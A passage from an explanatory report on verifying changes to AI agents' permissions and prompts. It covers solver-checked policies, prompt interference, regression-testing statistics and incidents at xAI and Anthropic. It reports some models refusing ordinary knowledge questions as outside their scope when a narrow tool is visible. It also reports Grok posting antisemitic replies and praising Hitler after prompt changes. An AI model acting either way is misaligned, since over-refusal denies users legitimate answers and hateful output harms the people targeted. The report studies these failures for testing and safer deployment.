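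The difference was larger in a test on older requirements documents for course registration, conference management and healthcare. The researchers derived 316 requests from the documents, each with an expected decision. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 correctly. The vocabulary from direct generation could express 253, and its policies decided 109 correctly.

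These results probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. A language model wrote the English requirements for the 200 cases from structured specifications, so they are more explicit than most real documents. Vatsa and colleagues have also not yet tested the system with human reviewers, so its accuracy when a busy engineer approves the pieces is unknown.

### What a solver can catch in a translation

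A solver can find some translation errors from the rules alone. It can detect a condition that allows every request, or one that allows none, like the refund rule that required both gold and platinum membership. If several requirements contradict each other, AutoCedar looks for a minimal set of conflicting conditions and reports it, so that someone can decide which condition to drop.

A consistent rule with the wrong meaning passes all these tests, and only someone who knows what the rule was meant to do will notice the error. Vatsa and colleagues give a plausible first attempt at "band members may download any track". Each user has a role, and the rule checks whether that role is "band member". The rule allows some requests, refuses others and contains no conflicts, but it also lets a member of any band download this band's album. The shop could make the same error by allowing anyone whose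 role is "customer" to look up orders, which would expose every customer's orders to all the others.

A solver also cannot report a requirement that nobody wrote down. AutoCedar checks only the kinds of request that its map covers. Cedar refuses all other requests by default, but if the model adds a rule allowing one, no check rejects that rule.

### Whether a partial specification is enough

These limits support a sceptical argument. Verifying a change means showing that the system will do only what people want, which requires a statement of what they want in every case. Nobody has such a statement for an agent that takes on open-ended tasks, so nobody can verify a change to it.

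*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents combine tools as they work and can visit arbitrary web addresses, so even the list of their possible actions is open-ended. OpenAI does not expect explicit rules ever to capture everything important about a model's behaviour. It compares its document on model behaviour to a written constitution, which needs later rulings for unanticipated cases.

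The weak point is the definition of verification, which asks for more than most release decisions need. The manager who considers a higher refund limit may be sure that the agent must pay refunds of up to $50 and must never pay $500 or more, and have no firm view on the amounts between. Let L be the requests that the policy must allow and U the requests that it may allow. A policy with permitted set P is acceptable if

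L ⊆ P ⊆ U

If the current limit is $200, raising it to $300 passes. Raising it to $600 fails, and the solver can return a $500 refund as the counterexample. Cutting it to $40 also fails, with a $41 refund as the counterexample. The manager gets a proof in each case without having to decide whether a $250 refund is a good idea.

Comparing the new behaviour with the old can require even less. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that, if the meaning of the policy language and the enforcement stay the same, narrowing the set of permitted actions preserves every earlier exclusion. So if the old policy allowed no request in some harmful set, the narrower one allows none either, even if nobody has written down what the set contains. When an edit allows something new, a person has to judge only the newly allowed requests, as in the Margrave study.

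Unlike the floor and ceiling, the comparison assumes that the old behaviour was acceptable. An unchanged full access mode would have passed it and kept exposing people's home folders. Narrowing also protects only against the system doing too much. If the manager removes the agent's right to look up orders, every old prohibition still holds, but customers can no longer find out where their parcels are.

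A partial specification can also grow as people discover what it lacks. Suppose a reviewer of the music app decides that "the producer" should mean only the producer of the album in question. AutoCedar sends that one sentence back for a new condition, keeps the existing approvals of the other sentences, and checks the new policy against the whole updated set of floors and ceilings. Someone still has to notice the gap, which often happens only after an incident.

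With the instruction "do not share sensitive information", neither a partial specification nor a comparison covers a kind of disclosure that nobody has thought of. The manager can still limit the damage, as with the cap on daily refunds, by letting the agent read only the current customer's record. An unforeseen leak then exposes one person's data instead of the whole customer database.

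## Why editing a prompt has no exact comparison

A solver can compare two versions of the shop's refund rule exactly, but if the manager adds "Keep replies under 100 words" to the system prompt, no program can compare the old and new prompts exactly, because a prompt gets its meaning differently from a policy.

Code computes what a policy means, but a prompt means whatever the model does with it. The closest thing to a definition uses probabilities. For a system prompt *p* and a conversation *x*, the model gives each possible reply *y* a probability M(*y* | *p*, *x*). Two prompts *p* and *p*′ are then equivalent if

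M(*y* | *p*, *x*) = M(*y* | *p*′, *x*) for every *x* and *y*

This definition is as exact as the one for policies, but it doesn't help the manager. Almost any edit, even an added comma, shifts some probabilities a little, so the answer is nearly always "not equivalent". The manager needs to know how much the replies change, and in which conversations. Listing every case is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token replies to a single message. A solver would have to handle a formula with billions of weights, whereas the refund rule had two or three conditions. Someone would also have to define which replies count as leaving out the return address.

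### No boundaries between the parts of a prompt

Policies are also easier to edit piece by piece. In Cedar, adding a forbid rule can only shrink the set of permitted requests, and adding a permit rule can only enlarge it. A reviewer can therefore tell the direction of the effect from the new rule alone.

There is no such shortcut for prompts. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks in which each token can draw on every token before it through *attention*. A heading such as "Returns policy" is just more tokens. It may lead the model to treat the next few lines as a unit, but nothing prevents a line about tone from influencing a decision about refunds. This removes the formal grounds for assuming that the parts of a prompt don't interfere with each other, but, as *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) acknowledges, it doesn't prove that they do in any particular prompt.

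Researchers have begun to trace such interference inside models. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies *attention heads* through which irrelevant text lowers accuracy. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. Blocking those heads from drawing on the irrelevant text recovered between 48.5% and 63.3% of the lost accuracy on four tasks. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

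### Interference in a job-scoring agent

Lin and Liu define interference between prompt parts so that people can measure it. Suppose a prompt consists of several *modules*, each a piece of text with its own purpose. Let s(*x*) be the score that one module leads the agent to give input *x*, and s′(*x*) the score after someone edits a different module. The effect of the edit is the average difference

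Δ = E[s′(*x*) − s(*x*)]

taken over inputs. If nobody intended the edit to affect the score, and the 95% interval for Δ excludes zero, the edit has interfered.

The test used career-ops, an open-source agent that evaluates job advertisements for job seekers. One of its scores, from 1 to 5, rates how well the candidate's background fits the job. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored 12 job descriptions three times with each of four prompts, for a total of 144 trials. The original prompt averaged 2.72, and the other three prompts each contained one edit.

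| Edit | Change in average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated 200-line module on evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.11 |
| Add a "Professional Chef" entry to a shared table of job types | +0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Change heading levels, emoji and section order, keeping the meaning | −0.08 | −0.25 to 0.08 |

None of the 12 jobs had anything to do with cooking, yet the chef entry raised the scores of eight of them. The agent's final recommendation did not change in any trial, so a test of recommendations alone would have passed all three edits. The score changes could still matter if another program used the scores. A job that moved from 3.9 to 4.07 would cross a cut-off of 4, and a ranked list could change order because the scores changed by different amounts.

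The result is less surprising because the chef entry went into a table that the fit score draws on. The recipe module, which really was unrelated, had no detectable effect. The two null results are also imprecise. Given the data, reformatting could have lowered scores by 0.25, which would be a larger effect than the chef entry's. The study covered only one model, one agent and 12 job descriptions, so it shows that such interference can happen but gives little idea of how common or how large it is elsewhere.

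### Too many combinations to test

If parts of a prompt can interfere, testing each part separately is not enough. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, lets users add *skills*, instruction files that other users have written. There are more than 10,000 of them. The number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

or about 50 million. If each pair needed 36 runs, as many as Lin and Liu used for each prompt, testing them all would take 1.8 billion runs. There are about 167 billion groups of three.

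A single user with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, which would take 6,840 runs to test. That is feasible, but it would be a lot of work to repeat whenever a skill or the model changes, and testing pairs would miss any effect that needs three skills together. Lin and Liu recommend testing a sample of pairs and choosing related ones more often. But of the four open-source projects they surveyed, OpenClaw relied on manual testing, and the others had automatic tests only for things like whether the prompt files were well formed.

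### How strongly current models react to wording

In the best-known measurement of prompt sensitivity, which is now dated, Sclar, Choi and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing a prompt's formatting without changing its meaning could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found a similar weakness in prompts that contain worked examples, where changing only the separator between the examples shifted accuracy by 30 points.

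Stronger models have since become much less sensitive to prompt changes on questions with one clear answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One just asked the question, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and one demanded only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku showed statistically that any differences between the prompts were smaller than two points.

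Some choices between values are also stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models which of two things they would deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour or a spaniel in a waterproof coat when rain is falling on both. Rewording 262 such questions did not reliably change how often four models put the living creature first.

We can infer little about the rest of a reply from these results, however. Ku's third prompt left accuracy unchanged but removed every explanation, which a shop's customers would notice. Recent models can also still fail badly with a particular prompt format. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all of them. The prompt followed a standard benchmark format with worked examples. In a rerun of one low-scoring task with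 a simpler prompt and no examples, GPT-5.4 got 143 of 154 cases right.

An edit that helps one model may not help another. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) had models calculate how electricity flows through a grid. The same change in prompt format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. A developer who switches models may have to learn again which wording works best.

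Models that act as judges seem especially sensitive to wording, which matters when a specification is a set of principles for a judge to apply. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on five versions of each judging instruction, with almost all randomness switched off. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, repeated runs of one version agreed at 0.89. Across the five versions, the paper's overall figure was 0.24, and the average in its breakdown by task was 0.40. In studies of human raters, rewording the instructions lowered agreement by only about 0.1. Judges were more consistent when the criterion was concrete, such as whether an answer follows from a given text.

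Part of that drop may reflect real differences in meaning. In one version the question is whether a reply is "understandable", and in another it is whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend". A reply can be understandable without being quite clear and easy to comprehend. Human raters gave the pairs of instructions an average of 76 out of 100 for equivalence.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty when they tested 23 models in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging sentences lowered them by 1.6. But the program that chose the synonyms turned the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" into a "ladder of necessities", which makes the question harder for people too. Larger models lost more points on this test and fewer on two others, so a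 larger model isn't necessarily less sensitive to rewording.

The newest models still have this weakness to some degree. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try. Chance variation between runs also lowers the second figure, so wording accounts for only part of the gap.

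### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025 several prompt edits changed its behaviour in public.

The effect of the first edit was easy to tell from its text. In February, users who looked at Grok's published prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

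On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. The article quotes a statement from xAI, which says that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement does not quote the added text. Whoever wrote it presumably wanted Grok to take that position when the topic came up, but Grok also raised the topic unprompted. xAI later published Grok's system prompts and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, introduced safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.

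Reviewing the prompt might not have prevented the next incident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

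To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a prompt and check whether the behaviour disappears. It identified three passages:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third asked it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

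None of the instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or any political position. According to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to be engaging, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. The harm therefore depended on the conversation. In a thread about gardening, an instruction to match the tone would produce a friendly reply, so a tester who tried only such threads would have seen nothing wrong.

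Outside observers could easily have suspected the wrong text. According to PolitiFact, xAI had added a line to the published prompt the weekend before the incident, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In its explanation, xAI named other lines, which had come in through the code.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) offers a possible reason why lines about style could outweigh a model's values. In 17 models with up to 72 billion weights, instructions about persona and format changed the models' internal processing deeply, while safety instructions barely affected it. Deeper changes tended to have larger effects on behaviour. The study does not explain the Grok incident, but it is a reason to test edits to tone as carefully as edits to safety rules.

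Ablation starts from a failure that someone has already seen. It can also mislead when parts of a prompt interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause a behaviour, removing one at a time changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Testing every combination of 20 suspect lines would take 2²⁰ (about a million) versions of the prompt.

xAI's next repair was another prompt edit. Its newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. As Willison (2025) reports, the company added a line saying that responses must come from independent analysis, and said it would monitor the results and adjust further as needed.

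### Permission edits that change the prompt

If a gate hides forbidden tools from the model, editing the permissions can also change the prompt. The solver still compares the two policies exactly, but its comparison doesn't cover the effects of the prompt change.

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how much a visible tool can affect a model's accuracy. They wrote 500 questions in ten subjects that models could answer from memory. Each model answered them once with no tool and once with a tool on the same subject that did not help answer the question. For example, a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather came with a weather lookup. Across six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one.

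| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool visible | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite rarely called the weather tool, so unnecessary calls cannot explain its losses. Without the tool, it correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed, but with the tool visible, it answered that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may talk about.

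A short instruction saying that tools are optional and do not limit the model's general knowledge recovered most of the lost answers. It raised Llama's score from 38.0% to 83.6%. But GPT-OSS 20B had hardly needed the instruction, and adding it reduced that model's tool use from 94.4% to 72.4% on questions that required the tool.

All six models are well behind today's best, the tools were always close to the subject of the question, and each model answered each question only once per condition. The effect also depends heavily on the model, since two of the six were almost unaffected. Still, other studies have found that the tool list matters. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, agents normally received only a selection of relevant tools. When the researchers gave one agent all 158 tools, its accuracy on tasks where tools help fell from 24.9% to 18.0%.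 Shuffling the order of the descriptions changed results considerably on tasks where tools don't help.

These researchers changed the tool list directly, not through a permission rule. That a permission edit can also alter answers on unrelated tasks is therefore an inference, but a small one, because the model receives the same text either way. Suppose the shop's manager bans store credit and the gate hides that tool. The agent might get better or worse at explaining how store credit works, or start offering refunds where it used to offer credit. The policy comparison would show only that the agent can no longer issue store credit.

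Developers can at least determine exactly whether a permission edit reaches the model this way, because a program can compute the tool list under the old and new policies and compare the two word for word. Under AWS's gateway, for example, raising the refund limit from $200 to $300 leaves the refund tool in the list, while lowering it to zero removes the tool. If the lists match and nothing else in the configuration has changed, the agent starts each task with the same text as before. Its input can then differ only after the gate decides a call differently, for example when a new refusal message enters the conversation.

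A harness can forbid a tool without hiding it from the model. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the list of visible tools separate from the permission check, so a developer can tighten a rule without changing the model's starting text, though the check will then refuse some calls. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) instead hides tools for security, since a model will not ordinarily pick a tool it cannot see. A request for a summary exposes only tools that read or transform data, and a request to delete something exposes the delete tool. The model's input then varies with the type of request, so a developer has to test a new prompt with each of those tool lists.

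## Testing a change before release

Developers test a reworded prompt by running the old and new versions on a set of tasks and comparing the results, because no program can compute how the rewording will change an agent's replies. How much they learn depends on which tasks they choose, how many they use, and whether they run both versions on the same ones.

### What counts as a regression when outputs vary

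Since a single newly failed task may be due to chance, developers have to define a regression in terms of rates. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, says that a new version has regressed if

p_new < p_old − δ

where p_old and p_new are the two versions' success rates on the same kind of task and δ is the largest fall the developers will tolerate.

A test can only estimate these rates, so Bhardwaj allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If the shop's manager tolerates a fall of up to one point, the edit fails when the 95% interval for the fall runs from 2 to 5 points, and passes when it runs from −0.5 (a slight gain) to 0.8. If the interval runs from −1 to 4, the test was too small to tell, and the manager needs more runs.

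Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Two replies that explain the same refund in different words are equally good, but a reply that leaves out the return address may or may not count as a failure. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at which software researchers listed distinguishing acceptable variations from regressions as an open problem.

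### Running both versions on the same tasks

Suppose the shop's agent resolves 60% of its test tasks, and the manager wants to know whether an edit has lowered that to 57%. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when the edit has no effect (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% *power*). These choices enter the formula as 1.960 and 0.842.

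If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.57, the bracket is 0.240 + 0.245 = 0.485, and n = 7.85 × 0.485 / 0.0009, or about 4,200.

If both versions get the same tasks, the formula becomes

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × f / d²

where d is the fall in the success rate and f is the *flip rate*, the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If one task in ten flips, n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 870. In a typical result, 57 of the 870 tasks would newly fail and 30 would newly succeed, a net loss of 27 tasks or 3 points.

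Testing both versions on the same tasks takes fewer tasks than giving each version a separate sample, because some tasks are always easy or always hard. With separate samples, one version may get more of the easy tasks by luck, and the test has to be large enough to rule that out. Sharing the tasks removes this source of luck. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) calculate that when the success rate is 50% and the two versions get different results on 10% of tasks, sharing the tasks cuts the variance of the measured difference to about a fifth.

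The standard way to analyse such results is *McNemar's test* (1947), which ignores every task on which the two versions agree. If an edit makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 57 to 30 would occur about once in 200 tests. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping tasks that are unlikely to flip, since they add cost but no information. On one benchmark, they could remove almost half the questions while keeping most of those that flipped.

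A smaller change in score can be more convincing than a larger one if fewer answers flipped. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of helping models answer questions about videos. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from a method that flipped few answers was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from one that flipped many.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps less if chance causes most of the flips, meaning tasks that pass under one version and fail under the other. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success under the old version and 57% under the new one, 49% of tasks would flip, and the paired test would also need about 4,200 tasks. Running the old version twice on the same tasks shows how many flips come from chance. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats the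 outcome of each run as fixed, so a test with one run per task does not measure how much the results would vary on a rerun. Running each task several times reduces this noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, in which collecting more responses per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run of a leading agent costs $5 to $15. At $5 a run, the paired test of the shop's edit costs $8,700 for both versions, and the unpaired test costs $42,000. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), 27 independent repetitions of the experiment were enough to detect an average change of about 6.5 points. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000.

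Developers can reduce the number of test runs by using a *sequential test*. After each run, it compares how probable the results so far would be with and without a regression. Testing stops once the results are sufficiently more probable under one explanation than the other, according to rules set in advance. In Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models and three kinds of task, this cut the number of runs by 78%. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level every hour and stopping at the first significant result would produce a false alarm rate far above 5%.

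### Showing that nothing got worse

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none, since a small enough test never finds anything. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, argues that anyone who claims two versions are equivalent should state a margin in advance and show that the difference lies inside it. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must fall entirely between −m and +m, where m is the margin. If the versions are in fact equally good, the number of tasks that gives an 80% chance of showing it is

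n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × f / m²

Singh's formula has 0.842 in place of 1.282 and gives smaller numbers, which provide only about a 60% chance.

| Share of tasks that flip | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point fall | Tasks needed to show a difference under 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 480 |
| 10% | 870 | 950 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 1,900 |

Tightening the margin is expensive. At a flip rate of 10%, a margin of one point takes about 8,600 tasks.

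A change can leave a system's true accuracy the same and still alter many of its answers. Singh compared language models with compressed copies of themselves. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the model and its copy had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Compression changes the weights, but a prompt edit can also produce gains and losses that cancel out. Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring program. When Singh changed the code that extracts the final answer from a model's text, measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23% to 57% for the same model output. Developers who change their scoring code therefore have to rescore the old version before they compare it with the new one.

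### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of the three changes to Claude Code described earlier, which passed its tests but made the product worse. The changes were live at various times between 4 March and 20 April.

Anthropic first changed the default reasoning effort. When it added Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, the default was high, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Based on internal tests, Anthropic expected medium effort to give slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. It made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in the program. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. The tests were right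 about the direction of the effect, but Anthropic learned from the complaints that it had misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed.

The second change was meant to save money and time without altering behaviour. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. To make this cheaper, Anthropic's servers store recently processed text in a *cache*, which expires after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, its whole history would have to be processed again, so on 26 March Anthropic began to drop the old reasoning once at that point. A bug made the program drop it on every later turn as well. If a user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of a task, the agent could lose the reasoning behind that task too. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and chose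 odd tools. Each shortened request also missed the cache, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when the team tested public versions. Finding the cause took more than a week, and the fix came on 10 April. When Anthropic later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code, the reviewer found the bug using the newer Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not using Opus 4.6.

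A single test could have detected this failure without a large sample, because code decides what text the model receives. The test would have simulated an idle hour, sent three more messages and checked that the model still received its reasoning from the first message when it answered the third. It would have failed every time. The existing tests missed the bug because none covered that situation.

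The third change was the prompt line on length, which Anthropic added because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. The company tested the line for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed that the length line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it on 20 April.

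Anthropic does not give the size of its original tests, but a fall of about three points is easy to miss. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, has 500 tasks. If 10% of them changed between pass and fail, a paired test on the full set would detect a three-point fall only about 56% of the time. A broader set also includes kinds of work that the line harms more, which more runs of the original tests would not have covered.

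The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Records of what the agent did were more informative. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, though the symptoms match.

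Bhardwaj turns this idea into a test by reducing the record of each run to a short list of numbers and comparing the lists from the old and new versions. In his experiments, this test detected 86% of regressions in cases where counting passes and failures detected none. But a difference in how an agent works is only a warning, since the new way may be better.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the version that the public gets. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines to measure what each one does. Instructions written for one model would apply only to that model. Changes that might make the model less intelligent would also get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. The new evaluations might have caught the problem with the length limit. They would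 probably not have changed the decision on reasoning effort, because the company already knew that quality would fall slightly.

### Testing groups of similar cases

An average over all tasks can hide a serious drop in one kind of task. If the shop's overall success rate falls by 3 points, the cause may be a 30-point drop among the tenth of customers who want to return a gift. Testing that group separately takes far fewer tasks than detecting the 3-point drop overall. If 40% of gift-return tasks have different outcomes under the old and new configurations, about 35 tasks are enough to detect a 30-point drop.

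Muse and colleagues tested two real prompt revisions to mini-SWE-agent, an open-source programming agent, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One revision replaced a strict text format for commands with standard tool calls. The share of bugs fixed rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but the agent did worse in 12 of the 60 groups they had divided the tasks into. The other revision mainly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the command for submitting it. The share of bugs fixed fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and the agent did worse in 28 of 52 groups.

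Their tool, CASPER, forms such groups and predicts which ones a change has harmed, so that developers can test those first. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the old version on every task and computes ten measurements from the agent's log, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent returned to the same file.
2. A search program tries many ways to divide the tasks into groups of 5 to about 19. It favours groups in which the agent worked in a similar way and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.
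3. It runs the new version on one to four tasks from each group. With 52 groups, that is between 52 and 208 runs instead of 500.
4. A statistical model trained on earlier changes uses the difference in failures, and the share of the group tested, to label each group as worse, better or unchanged. CASPER puts the groups it labels worse at the top of the list.

Muse and colleagues tested CASPER's ordering on the two prompt revisions and on two switches to a different model. They measured how quickly someone working down the list would find the groups that had got worse. CASPER's order beat a random order by 8% to 49%. It did better with more test runs per group, but even one run per group gave some improvement.

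The true benefit is probably smaller. The researchers tried 12 variants of the method and reported the best one for each change, choosing it on the same data. They also counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, which in a group of five can mean one more failed task. Such rises can happen by chance, especially because CASPER builds its groups from a single run of the old version. If a group contains only tasks that succeeded in that run, some of them by luck, it will tend to look worse on a second run even if nothing has changed. Running the old version again would show how many groups look worse without any change.

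CASPER also must be adapted for other kinds of work. One of its measurements compares the files the agent edited with those in the correct solution, and a customer-service conversation has no equivalent. The shop's manager could start more simply, by grouping conversations by what the customer wants and always testing the groups in which a mistake is expensive.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

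Removing a line and rerunning the tests measures what that line does in the current prompt with the current model. Anthropic found the harmful length limit this way, and xAI traced Grok's antisemitic replies similarly. Both companies were looking for the cause of a known problem. Anthropic now plans to remove and test lines routinely, which takes many more runs.

Suppose the shop's prompt has 60 lines. A paired test of each line on 870 tasks requires one set of runs with the full prompt and one with each line removed, or about 53,000 runs. Even if no line matters, about three will appear to matter by chance at 5% significance. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. That raises the tasks needed per line from 870 to about 1,900 and the total to almost 120,000 runs. Removing whole blocks first, then testing single lines only in the blocks that matter,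 takes fewer runs.

Testing every line of a prompt individually still misses the effects of lines that duplicate each other. Parts of a prompt can also interfere, so the result for one line may no longer hold after someone edits another. Anthropic attributes the damage from its length limit to the way the limit combined with other prompt changes.

### Releasing a change gradually

Tests cover only the situations that developers thought to include. In a gradual release, a small, randomly chosen share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Developers widen the share if the results hold up and otherwise withdraw the change. A *soak period* keeps the change at one stage for a set time so that slower faults can appear. For example, a bug that occurs only after an hour of inactivity will not show up in the first ten minutes.

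How soon a gradual release reveals a fall depends on the system's traffic. Each customer talks to only one version, so the comparison is unpaired and needs the larger samples. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day and sends a tenth of them to the new version, detecting a fall from 60% to 57% takes about 2,400 conversations with that version, or 24 days. A service with a million conversations a day that sends 1% to the new version would have enough within about five hours. Replaying recorded conversations through the new version avoids some of this delay.

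A gradual release also limits how many people a fault can hurt, even a fault too small to detect. But it is a poor way to find out whether an agent deletes files, because if it does, users lose their files. If several changes go out together, each needs its own random division of users so that developers can tell which change caused which complaint. Anthropic could not easily do this in March and April.

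### Changes that regulators expect companies to foresee

The EU's AI Act gives some companies a reason to forecast their changes in writing. It sets strict rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that sifts job applications. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must assess whether the system meets these rules before selling it or putting it into use. The Act, as published in 2024, defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

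A system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider, with all of a provider's legal duties, even if it did none of the original development.

Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A prompt edit does not involve learning, so this exception probably does not cover it. To reword its prompt, the provider of a job-application system would have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, and show either that the first assessment had planned for such edits or that the new wording does not affect compliance. For example,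 the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so the provider would need a test of the kind described above to know whether the edit had lowered accuracy.

These rules do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 96*, requires the Commission to develop guidelines on how the provisions on substantial modification work in practice. Official technical standards, which would give companies a recognised way to comply, are also late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only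 one, on quality management.

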